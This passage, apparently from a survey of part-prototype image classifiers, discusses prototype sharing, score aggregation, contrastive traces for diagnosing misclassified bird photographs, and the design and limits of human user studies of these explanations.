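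The evidence that this keeps prototypes on the bird is weaker. On uncropped photographs, 63.9 percent of the heat map lay inside the bird's outline with the new prototypes and 63.1 percent with the ordinary ones. The original ProtoPNet scored only 48.7 percent, so most of the improvement over it must come from other changes to the design. The new prototypes did better than the ordinary ones on another measure. Average activation outside the bird was 28.7 percent of the average inside it, compared with 34.5 percent for the ordinary prototypes.

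### Adding points only to a prototype's own class

Huang and colleagues address the conflict in the final layer, with a change they call score aggregation. Each class total uses only the class's own prototypes:

class total = Σ v · s

v = eʷ / (the sum of eʷ over the class's prototypes)

Here s is a prototype's similarity score and w is a number the network learns for that prototype. The weights v are always positive and add up to 1 within each class, so the total is a weighted average. Keeping the weights positive also removes an oddity that Huang and colleagues found in ProtoPNet, where refitting the final layer can give a prototype a negative weight for its own class. A strong match with a chipping sparrow's wing would then lower the score for the chipping sparrow class.

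To see whether species could now have similar prototypes, they counted how many prototypes from other classes had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with each prototype. The table gives the average count and the accuracy on the bird photographs.

| Backbone | Similar prototypes, without aggregation | Similar prototypes, with aggregation | Accuracy without, % | Accuracy with, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 3.9 | 8.5 | 82.3 | 83.6 |
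| ResNet-152 | 4.7 | 9.8 | 83.8 | 84.3 |
| VGG-19 | 7.3 | 10.8 | 80.6 | 82.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.2 | 11.8 | 83.4 | 84.8 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the ordinary final layer discourages prototypes for parts that several species share. The counts fit this explanation, and part consistency also rose. But the layer's negative weights can't be the whole reason, because at their starting value they only make the differences between class totals 50 percent larger. The network therefore trains exactly as if the negative weights were zero and the positive weights were 1.5.

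Score aggregation makes other changes that could explain the result. It replaces a sum with an average, keeps every own-class weight positive, and prevents weights from becoming unequal between classes later. The experiment doesn't test these changes separately. The loss still contains the separation term, so some of the conflict remains.

A high cosine similarity doesn't prove that two prototypes represent the same part either. One could check whether both prototypes in each similar pair activate on the wing in photographs of both species. Even if they do, the prediction may be no more reliable. With equal weights, the two classes would still nearly tie on the invented sparrow photograph, with 3.0 for the chipping sparrow and 2.9 for the field sparrow.

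### One prototype for several species

Score aggregation gives the two sparrows separate but similar wing prototypes. ProtoPool, ProtoPShare and ProtoTree let both species share one. If a shared wing prototype scored 2.2 and had a weight of 1 for both sparrows, it would add 2.2 points to each total. Anyone comparing the totals could see that the wing favours neither species and that the label depends on the heads. Sharing also leaves fewer prototypes to inspect, since ProtoPool uses about 200 for the birds instead of 2,000.

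The main objection, which Ma and colleagues raise, is that a shared prototype's picture often comes from a different species than the one it supports, which can make the explanation look like nonsense. In one of their examples, ProtoPool matched the head of a brown thrasher with the blue head of a barn swallow. In another, it justified a car's label by comparing the front of a BMW with that of an Audi. They acknowledge that sharing can make a concept clearer, because other classes may supply good examples of it. Their own model matched a Baltimore oriole's wings with a prototype that the species shares with similar birds, such as the orchard oriole. In their experience, however, sharing more often makes concepts less clear.

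The thrasher and the swallow may share a feature that isn't obvious from a single crop, so a strange picture doesn't prove that prototype sharing has failed. The measurements are also inconclusive, since ProtoPool had lower purity than ProtoPNet but a higher consistency score.

If a prototype mixes different parts, splitting it may help. *Personalized Interpretability* describes a prototype that matched both the heads and the wings of birds, which the method split into a head prototype and a wing prototype. When the method split ten prototypes chosen by an automatic rule, their purity rose from 0.84 to 0.90, with no loss of accuracy. These ten were already fairly pure, so the result doesn't show how well splitting works on the least pure prototypes.

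### Galleries with several species

Sharing also makes galleries harder to interpret. A mix of species labels doesn't show what the crops have in common, though Chen and colleagues treated prototypes with mixed-class galleries as mostly background that could be pruned.

| What the crops show | Mostly one species | Several species |
|---|---|---|
| The same body part | A part typical of that species | A part that the species share |
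| Background | A habitat clue | General background, such as leaves or sky |
| Unrelated things | A prototype with no single meaning | A prototype with no single meaning |

If four sparrow species had indistinguishable wings and about 30 training photographs each, only about a quarter of a wing prototype's best matches would come from its own species, though every match could still show a wing. A pruning rule based only on species labels might remove this prototype and keep one that matched the water behind a single species of seabird. Wang and colleagues show background prototypes for the sooty albatross, the Florida jay and the summer tanager in an ordinary ProtoPNet, so prototypes that belong to a particular species can also match background.

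Pruning a prototype for a part that species really do share can also make the network worse at recognizing the species that loses it. Removing the chipping sparrow's wing prototype from the invented network would lower the chipping sparrow's total from 3.1 to 1.0 and raise the field sparrow's from 2.8 to 3.85, so the network would misclassify the photograph. With ten prototypes per class, the effect would usually be smaller, and refitting the final layer could correct some of it.

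A better rule would use the content of the crops as well as their species. The bird dataset has part labels and outlines, so a program can check whether each match lies on the bird and which part it contains. A prototype that matches the wing in several sparrow species is worth keeping, even if it doesn't distinguish between them. A prototype whose matches fall mostly outside the outlines is a candidate for removal, after a check that the activation map hasn't misplaced them.

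### Two published mistakes

Ma and colleagues give two examples of birds that both ProtoPNet and ProtoConcepts, their version of it, misclassified. A cedar waxwing was labelled a cardinal, and a black tern was labelled a long-tailed jaeger. The middle column of the table lists the resemblances they saw in the matched pictures, and the last column gives the cause that each resemblance suggests.

| Mistake | Resemblance | Possible cause |
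|---|---|---|
| Waxwing as cardinal | Colour of the fruit in the waxwing's beak | Wrong region |
| Waxwing as cardinal | Triangular outline of the head | Shared feature |
| Waxwing as cardinal | Dark strip around the eye | Shared feature |
| Waxwing as cardinal | Points at the back of the head | Shared feature, perhaps the same one as the outline |
| Tern as jaeger | Contrast between grey and white | Ambiguous feature |
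| Tern as jaeger | Black head | Shared feature |
| Tern as jaeger | Shape of the body | Ambiguous or shared feature |

The fruit was the only resemblance that Ma and colleagues could find in ProtoPNet's comparison. It isn't part of the bird, so if it decided the classification, the network made an error. Covering the fruit would test whether it did. The other three resemblances come from ProtoConcepts' additional pictures and are more reasonable, since both species have a crest and dark markings on the face. The outline and the points at the back of the head may both describe the crest, which would make them a single reason.

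For the tern, "contrast between grey and white" could refer to the colours, their arrangement, or just a sharp change in brightness. The black head is easier to interpret because a black tern and a long-tailed jaeger can both have a dark cap.

Ma and colleagues conclude that the algorithms show why these birds are hard to tell apart. That reasonably explains why the wrong species scored highly, but not why it scored higher than the correct one. A waxwing prototype should match a waxwing's crest at least as well as a cardinal prototype does. Explaining the mistake also requires the waxwing's rows, which might show that the yellow tip of its tail wasn't visible or that the network had no prototype for that feature.

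Two examples also can't show how common each cause is. ProtoConcepts was 77.9 percent accurate with the backbone used for these pictures, so it misclassified about 1,280 of the 5,794 test photographs.

### Telling the causes apart

The table gives an observation that would support each of the four causes.

| Cause | Typical sign in the traces | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong region | The wrong class gets points from the background or from a different part | Altering that region corrects the label |
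| Right region, ambiguous feature | The part is right, but colour, shape or texture could explain the match | Altering just one of these properties removes the wrong class's lead |
| Shared feature | Both classes get similar points from the same part | The prototype scores about equally on new photographs of both species |
| Missing distinguishing feature | A row that usually helps the true class has a low score | The score recovers in a photograph where the feature is visible |

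*Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) describes a network that relied on the wrong region when it read a handwritten 2 as a 3. Its strongest match was between blank areas on the right of the test image and on the right of a prototype for 3. The paper suggests that the error occurred because no prototype for 2 matched all the patterns in the image at once. If so, the blank area raised the score for 3, and this decided the label only because 2 had no good match.

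Causes often combine like this. A shared feature can't produce a mistake by itself if it gives both classes the same number of points. It produces a near-tie, and something else then decides the prediction. In the sparrow example, that could be a slight change in lighting on the head.

A missing feature is the hardest cause to see, because a trace consists of matches. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) compares a teapot with a vase. The spout may be enough to explain why an object is a teapot rather than a vase, although it doesn't fully explain what makes it a teapot. If the spout is hidden, the handle and rounded body may still match, and the missing spout appears only as a low score in the teapot's trace. Other photographs of the same class can help show whether the feature was hidden or the network never learned it. If none of the class's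 prototypes matches the spout in any of them, a clearer photograph won't help.

Another way to study a mistake is to find the smallest change that would reverse it. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) defines a contrastive explanation as a set of features, with no unnecessary members, that can change the prediction if they change. It uses this idea to find concepts whose removal would correct the label of a misclassified image. In the invented near-tie, any one of the four similarity scores forms such a set, because moving it by just over 0.2 in the right direction reverses the prediction. Chen and colleagues' woodpecker would still lead by 3.231 points if it lost all the points from its two strongest matches. The size of the smallest set is therefore a useful measure of how close a decision was.

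### Traces of the margin

A contrastive trace lists what each row contributes to the margin between two classes. For classes P and Q, a prototype's contribution is

contribution to the margin = s · (weight for P − weight for Q)

where s is its similarity score. These contributions add up exactly to P's total minus Q's. For the sparrows, each chipping sparrow prototype contributes 1.5 times its score, and each field sparrow prototype contributes −1.5 times its score:

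| Part | Chipping sparrow prototype | Field sparrow prototype | Net contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 5.85 | −5.40 | 0.45 |
| Wing | 3.15 | −3.30 | −0.15 |
| Total | 9.00 | −8.70 | 0.30 |

The contrastive trace shows that the head determined the label and that the wings slightly favoured the field sparrow, even though the ordinary trace presented them as a reason for choosing the chipping sparrow.

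*Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) extends the idea to classifiers without prototypes. It automatically extracts visual concepts from the network and divides the margin between two classes among those concepts. It also distinguishes shared, one-sided and directly contrastive effects. In a prototype network, a wing that adds 2 points to both sparrows would have a shared effect. A head that adds points to only one sparrow would have a one-sided effect, and one that also subtracts points from the other would have a directly contrastive effect. On ImageNet photographs, the method found influences on particular pairs of classes that ordinary importance scores missed.

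### Contrast with isolated parts

Subtraction doesn't fix a row whose evidence comes from outside the displayed region. Tomczyk and colleagues tested several vision transformers by processing each displayed region separately, so that no information could reach it from the others. The accuracy of their transformer version of ProtoPNet on the bird photographs fell from 82.9 to 42.6 percent, and retraining the last layers raised it only to 54.3 percent. The displayed regions alone were often not enough to identify the species. A contrastive trace of such a network could attribute a difference to the wing when it came from the head.

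Their own model, IsoPartFormer, avoids this by isolating each part from the start. Its traces compare the predicted class with the three that score next highest:

contribution = the term for the predicted class − the average of the terms for the next three classes

Each part's term is a constant times the share of the bird that the part covers times (cosine − 1), where the cosine measures how well the part matches the class's prototype. A cosine can't exceed 1, so a term is never positive, and a trace for one class would list only deductions. The contrastive version shows which parts raised the predicted class's score relative to its rivals. If a part covers 30 percent of the bird and has a cosine of 0.9 for the predicted class and 0.8 for each rival, it contributes 0.03 times the constant. With the same cosines, a part that covers 5 percent contributes a sixth as much, so a small but distinctive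 beak may have little influence by itself.

The removal tests described earlier are the best evidence that these traces are informative. In another check, Tomczyk and colleagues replaced the learned class prototypes with random ones. The new contributions did not correlate with the old ones, so the explanations depend on what the model learned about the classes.

They also measured accuracy on the most ambiguous quarter of the test photographs, those for which a separate model was least certain between its top two classes. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

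| Version | All test photographs, % | Most ambiguous quarter, % |
|---|---|---|
| Parts with full attention | 89.9 | 68.0 |
| Parts isolated | 89.2 | 65.7 |
| Parts refined using smaller sub-parts | 89.2 | 65.4 |
| Terms for pairs of parts added | 90.0 | 68.3 |
| Last layers trained with isolated parts | 91.9 | 74.7 |

Isolation lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points on the ambiguous photographs, over three times the drop on the full set, which suggests that context matters more when species look alike. The pair terms more than made up for this loss, perhaps because two parts can be distinctive together when neither is distinctive alone. Training the last layers raised accuracy the most. However, Tomczyk and colleagues don't report the accuracy on the ambiguous quarter of a model trained the same way with full attention, so the final loss from isolation on these photographs is unknown.

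The average margin over three rivals can hide a near-tie. If the predicted class scores 10 and the next three score 9.8, 6 and 5, the contributions add up to 3.07, although the runner-up is only 0.2 behind. A part's contribution can also change sign. If its terms are −1 for the predicted class, −0.5 for the runner-up and −2 for each of the other two, it contributes 0.5 to the average margin but −0.5 to the margin over the runner-up. For a close decision, the trace should compare the predicted class with the runner-up alone.

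### Comparing the true, predicted and runner-up classes

To investigate a mistake, it makes sense to compare the true, predicted and runner-up classes. The true class is often the runner-up, so there are only two classes to compare. When the true label is unknown, as it is for most new photographs, a natural comparison is between the two highest-scoring classes.

The galleries need the usual precautions, such as new photographs and a random sample beside the strongest matches. They should also include the same number of photographs from each species, or a prototype might appear to match one species more often just because the dataset has more photographs of it. The consistency score can't replace this comparison between species, because it covers only photographs of the prototype's own class.

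The trace should have one row for each prototype, showing its similarity score, its points for each class, and its contribution to the margin. Sorting the rows by the absolute size of that contribution puts those that decided the label first and shared features lower down. A final row can combine everything the table leaves out, so the contributions still add up to the margin. For the sparrow photograph, a person would see the two heads, the two wings and the narrow margin together.

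Recording the likely causes of each mistake in a random sample is also useful. If 30 out of 100 mistakes involve a wrong region, the true share is probably between about 21 and 39 percent. That is precise enough to decide whether to work first on the backgrounds or on the features that distinguish similar species.

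## What people understand from prototypes and traces

A program can run most of the checks described so far, but an explanation only works if people draw the right conclusions from it. Several groups of researchers have therefore shown prototypes to people who had no part in building the models. Their results seem to conflict, largely because they put different questions to their participants:

- Does a prototype's picture, or its gallery, show one recognisable thing?
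- Does the matched region in a new photograph look similar to the prototype?
- Does the explanation help a person predict what the model will do, or notice when it is wrong?

Recognising what a prototype shows, accepting its match and predicting the network's label are separate judgements. Suppose a prototype's picture shows an albatross's head, but the network matches it to a wing in a new photograph and adds the resulting points to the albatross's total. A participant could recognise the head, reject the match and still predict the label from the points.

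### Believing a prediction and choosing between classes

In *HIVE* (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations), Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the first human studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. They recruited 950 people on Mechanical Turk, 50 for each of 19 studies. Most participants had only heard of machine learning or knew the basics. For comparison, the researchers also tested GradCAM and BagNet, which colour the image regions supporting a class.

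The researchers simplified the prototype explanations after pilot studies because the full versions overwhelmed participants. The ProtoPNet version showed the matched regions but omitted most of the technical details. They hid the species names in every study so that nobody could answer from knowledge of birds.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. For the prototype models, they also rated the similarity of each match. The table gives the results on CUB-200-2011 photographs.

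| Explanation | Correct predictions believed, % | Wrong predictions believed, % | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 5.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 3.2 |

In the distinction task, participants had to choose the correct class from four options, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. On photographs the model had classified correctly, participants chose the right class 54.5 percent of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8 percent with ProtoTree, 71.2 percent with GradCAM and 45.6 percent with BagNet.

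ProtoPNet's 54.5 percent is compatible with the result of Ma and colleagues, whose participants did no better than chance when they chose between the two highest-scoring classes. Someone who could rule out the two weakest of four classes, and then guessed between the remaining two, would be right half the time. People may be able to reject an implausible class but not to separate two similar ones.

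The ProtoTree task was different because participants had to make some of the model's decisions themselves. The tree had 511 branching points and used up to ten of them per image. Participants saw all but the last two of the model's decisions. For those two, they judged whether the prototype was present, which led them to one of four classes. They understood decision trees, since they answered 86.5 percent of the questions about a simple example correctly, so their low score mostly shows that they disagreed with the network about similarity.

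Kim and colleagues also compared people's similarity ratings with the networks' scores. For ProtoTree, they found almost no correlation (0.06). For ProtoPNet, whose scores aren't comparable between images, they used rank correlations and got −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other. Neither was statistically significant, which they took as evidence of a semantic gap.

The ProtoPNet result is less clear than that suggests. The reported p-values (0.49 and 0.12) fit a correlation calculated from only ten points, presumably one for each prototype in an explanation, ranked from the strongest match down. If so, a negative correlation means people partly agreed with the network, and −0.52 is fairly strong. With ten points, even a correlation of −0.6 would not have been significant.

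### Why people believe wrong predictions

On average, participants believed about 60 percent of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, which can also make a headlight seem a sensible match for a bird's eye. Explanations encourage this bias because they show only the best matches for a single class. Someone who sees five pairs of roughly similar bird parts can easily find a resemblance in each, but can't see whether another species matched better.

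Rectangular crops can make this worse. In *This looks like what?*, a survey of part-prototype networks, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) point out that a rectangle often contains several visual features, so it's unclear which one the model used. Their example is a network that sorts neighbourhoods by house price from pictures. If a crop contains trees, parked cars and a wide road, a viewer can choose whichever seems to explain the price.

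The judgements in the agreement task would help little in practice. Suppose a ProtoPNet is right on 80 of 100 photographs, and people believe its predictions at the rates in the table. They would believe about 59 correct predictions and 11 wrong ones, so 85 percent of the predictions they believed would be correct, compared with 80 percent if they believed everything. They would also reject about 21 correct predictions to catch 9 wrong ones. With ProtoTree's rates, only 81 percent of the believed predictions would be correct.

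HIVE can't show how much of this belief came from the explanations, because it had no comparison group without them. A group given neither species names nor explanations would have had nothing to judge. Participants may have expected a computer to be right most of the time and answered accordingly.

People also misjudged their own understanding. They rated it 3.8 out of 5 on average after the task and 3.5 after seeing their results, and several said they had done worse than they expected. They still valued the explanations, and would give them up only for a model that was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, or 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving. Asking people only whether they like or understand an explanation could therefore give a good score to one that hardly helps them.

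### Testing pictures, matches and predictions separately

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object to several features of HIVE. It tested only two part-prototype models, both on the same dataset. It used graded ratings, which are unreliable if people disagree about what each grade means, and rectangular crops, which can cover far more than the activated area. It also sorted the prototypes by class and hid their similarity scores, although the model relies on those scores.

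They also object that HIVE used the correct species as its standard even though participants might know nothing about birds. This objection is less convincing, because participants could compare pictures without naming the species, and people who use a bird classifier often can't name the bird either.

For their own study, Davoodi and colleagues trained six part-prototype models on photographs of birds, cars and seven groups of cats, dogs and their relatives. They also included ACE, which finds visual concepts but doesn't classify images. Instead of rectangles, they drew outlines around the areas where activation was above 70 percent. (These outlines still follow the activation map, so they can mark the wrong pixels.) Workers on Mechanical Turk then took part in three separate tests:

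1. For prototype pictures, they compared two marked patches from different models and chose the better one, both or neither. A good patch had to contain identifying parts of the animal or car and nothing else.
2. For matches, they compared two pairs of images, each with a prototype and the region it matched in a new photograph. They chose the pair whose regions were closer in meaning, both or neither.
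3. For predictions, they saw the ten most activated prototypes for a photograph, with their matches, relative activations and class numbers, and guessed which class the model had chosen.

The table gives the percentage of pictures and matches that people accepted, and of predictions that they guessed correctly.

| Method | Pictures accepted, % | Matches accepted, % | Predictions guessed, % |
|---|---|---|---|
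| TesNet | 95.18 | 42.98 | 92.86 |
| ProtoTree | 89.56 | 34.97 | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.50 | 40.41 | 96.01 |
| ProtoPool | 61.11 | 31.71 | 48.77 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.26 | 35.03 | 89.92 |
| ACE | 53.25 | 30.56 | not tested |
| SPARROW | 51.79 | 36.74 | 85.40 |

(SPARROW is a version of ProtoPNet with extra penalties meant to make its prototypes more coherent.)

For every method, people accepted fewer than half of the matches, even though the researchers had chosen the prototypes that mattered most for each classification. This agrees with HIVE's finding for ProtoTree and doesn't depend on graded ratings. The pairing doesn't seem to have distorted the results much. For instance, ProtoPNet's pictures passed 74.58 percent of the time beside TesNet's, which people usually preferred.

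The high scores for guessing predictions need to be interpreted more cautiously. Each prototype came with its class number, and the instructions told participants to look at those numbers. If seven of the ten rows belonged to class 41, a participant could answer "41" without looking at the pictures. ProtoPool's low score fits this explanation, because each of its prototypes came with three class numbers, which made counting harder. The test shows that people can follow the scoring when the scores are visible. Finding out whether the pictures helped would require repeating the test without them.

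The test also left out the photographs that were hardest to explain. Davoodi and colleagues used only photographs for which the model's prediction stayed the same after they removed all but the ten most activated prototypes. For ProtoPool, only 12 percent of predictions on the bird photographs stayed the same, and keeping 100 of its 202 prototypes raised this to only 39 percent.

With only seven prototypes, one per class, TesNet was still about 88 percent accurate on the cats and dogs, although the prototypes looked very different from the regions they matched. The network only needs the right class's prototype to be closer than the others, so a fox can match the fox prototype without looking much like it. This helps explain why so many matches looked wrong.

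### Why ProtoTree's pictures look so clear

People accepted 89.56 percent of ProtoTree's pictures, yet only 10.0 to 21.5 percent of its prototypes passed Huang and colleagues' consistency test. This is probably mainly because Davoodi and colleagues showed people one marked patch from one photograph, while the consistency score is based on what a prototype matches across 30 photographs. If a prototype's own picture shows a clear head, people will accept it even if the prototype matches wings and branches in other photographs.

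The test of matches supports this, since acceptance fell from 89.56 to 34.97 percent when people also saw a second photograph. That was the largest drop for any method in the table.

Other differences between the studies may contribute. Davoodi and colleagues combined results from birds, cars, cats and dogs, and used a different backbone. Some prototypes that people might well accept, such as one for yellow feathers, also fail on the consistency score. To separate these causes, researchers could show people galleries of random matches for the same ProtoTree prototypes. If acceptance fell to around 20 percent, the use of a single patch would explain most of the discrepancy.

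TesNet did well on both measures, but even its figure of 95.18 percent applies only to the pictures.

### Criteria for a visual assessment

To judge prototypes by eye, people need to agree on what to look for. Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, propose four criteria:

- The picture shows a distinct thing that people recognise.
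- Different prototypes show different things.
- A prototype still finds its part when the part is larger, shifted or rotated.
- The part is relevant to the task, as wheels are for recognising cars.

They found problems with all four in ProtoPNet. A prototype that showed a rusty blackbird's neck also matched eyes and beaks. Five of the ten prototypes for the western grebe showed its neck. When they cropped a grebe photograph to the head, two of the three closest prototypes came from other classes. Some snowmobile prototypes showed only background. ProtoTree was less affected by cropping and rotation, but many prototypes along its decision paths were barely related to the predicted class.

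A user study with 15 participants used ten everyday classes, so participants didn't need to know about birds. They saw a class's prototypes, or for ProtoTree the prototypes along the class's path, and had to guess the class. They were right 98 percent of the time with ProtoPNet and 55 percent with ProtoTree, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. But when they judged the prototypes one at a time, they found only 27 percent of ProtoPNet's and 20 percent of ProtoTree's fully useful for identifying the class.

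These results don't conflict, because participants could guess the class from a single picture. Some of the snowmobile prototypes show the whole vehicle, so participants could guess "snowmobile" however poor the others were. A high score in this game is therefore weak evidence about the quality of individual prototypes. It is even weaker evidence about prototypes for similar classes, since ten everyday objects are much easier to tell apart than ten kinds of sparrow.

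The study's researchers also asked whether each prototype was redundant, but they couldn't tell whether an answer of "not redundant" meant that the prototype showed something new or something meaningless. Asking people to name what each picture shows, and comparing the names, would avoid this ambiguity.

Researchers can also test prototypes on synthetic images, where they know which features distinguish each class. In another experiment, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues created classes that each contained two solid shapes found in no other class. ProtoPNet learned two similar prototypes for each class, rather than one for each shape as people would expect. One shape was enough to identify the class, so the network could classify the images without learning the other.

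### Recent user studies

Elhadri and colleagues reviewed 53 papers published between 2019 and 2025 and found that the field has no agreed way to evaluate these explanations. Of the 53 papers, 45 proposed methods and only three were analyses. Researchers mostly rely on automatic measures, which may not work for comparing different kinds of models. Testing explanations with experts on real tasks is widely considered the best approach, but it's rare because it takes so much money and effort. The review covers only leading venues, so it may have missed some user studies.

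Studies from 2026 borrow parts of the earlier designs, often for tasks other than classifying photographs. *ProtoSSL* (2026), which concerns heart recordings, adapts Davoodi and colleagues' questions. Participants say which of two models has the better example of a diagnosis, and also whether each example is good on its own, since the better one may still be bad.

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study of how well two groups of 25 people could anticipate a simulated racing car's decisions in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Anticipating decisions is closer to practical use than giving a rating, because a person may have to decide when to take over from the system. People also rated the automatically chosen prototypes almost as highly as ones selected by humans.

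*ProDG* (2026) includes a useful control. Participants saw two explanations for the same image, one built from the classes that the model activated most strongly and one from random classes, and chose the better match. On ImageNet, they did significantly better than chance, so the explanations contained some relevant information. But random classes are an easy comparison, because they can be as different from the image as a truck is from a sparrow. For a classifier that confuses sparrow species, the alternative explanation should come from the runner-up class.

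A user study has also tested part consistency. Pardyl and colleagues report that it confirmed their measurements, in which DisParQ's concepts were more consistent across images than concepts based on language.

### Designing a study

A new study should begin with a random sample of prototypes. If people find a single concept in 60 of 100 randomly chosen galleries, the true share among all the prototypes is probably between about 50 and 70 percent. The galleries should contain new photographs and some weaker matches.

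Shuffled galleries show how readily people find a concept where there is none. To make one, researchers can take a crop from each of ten prototypes of the same species, so that the birds still look alike but the parts differ. If several of the prototypes match the head, part labels can help researchers choose crops of different parts. Suppose people see one concept in 85 percent of the real galleries and 60 percent of the shuffled ones. Most of the 85 percent could then come from the raters' willingness to find a pattern.

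Raters shouldn't know which galleries are shuffled, which model a gallery comes from or what result the researchers expect. In *Personalized Interpretability*, users marked a prototype as inconsistent, sorted its patches into two concepts and then judged whether the resulting prototypes were more consistent. People who have just made a correction may be inclined to approve of the result, so a separate group should make the final comparison. Using different people for galleries and matches also helps, because someone who has already called a prototype "head" may look for a head in every match.

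Researchers should report how often raters agree, but a plain percentage can be misleading. Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each accept 90 percent of the galleries, they will agree on 82 percent of them by chance (0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1). If they actually agree on 85 percent, κ is only 0.17, so their agreement about particular galleries is only slightly better than chance.

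The rules for excluding raters can also affect the result. Davoodi and colleagues admitted only people who answered all seven practice comparisons as the researchers expected. This keeps out careless raters, but also people who see similarity differently. *PiPS* (2026), a study of explanations for models that label every pixel, excluded anyone who gave the same answer to every question. That could remove someone who thought all the explanations were poor. Checks with an obvious answer, such as comparing two copies of the same crop, are safer.

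To test whether explanations help people catch errors, a study needs both correct and wrong predictions, and it should tell participants in advance that half are wrong. Otherwise they may believe most predictions because they expect the model to be accurate. The main result should be the difference between the share of correct predictions they believe and the share of wrong ones. Explanations would be useless if participants believed 90 percent of both, but helpful if they believed 70 percent of the correct predictions and 30 percent of the wrong ones.

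Researchers can plant errors to check what people miss. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, researchers added misleading patches to bird photographs and trained a ProtoPNet on them. They identified 27 of its 1,509 prototypes that clearly matched the patches and that users ought to remove. With a list like this, a study can count the bad prototypes that people overlook and the good ones they remove by mistake. The list may be incomplete, though, because the researchers made it by looking at pictures, and a prototype can respond to a patch without visibly showing it.

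For similar classes, participants should see the explanations for the two highest-scoring classes and guess which one the model predicted. One group should see the full traces, another only the numbers, and a third only the pictures. If people do as well with the numbers alone as with the full traces, the pictures aren't helping them guess. If they do no better than chance with the pictures alone, the pictures don't show them what separates the two classes.

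Each group has to be fairly large because individual scores vary so much. In HIVE's distinction task with ProtoPNet, their standard deviation was about 30 percentage points. At that level, a study with two groups of 50 would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 17 points. Detecting a difference of 10 points with the same probability would require about 140 people per group.
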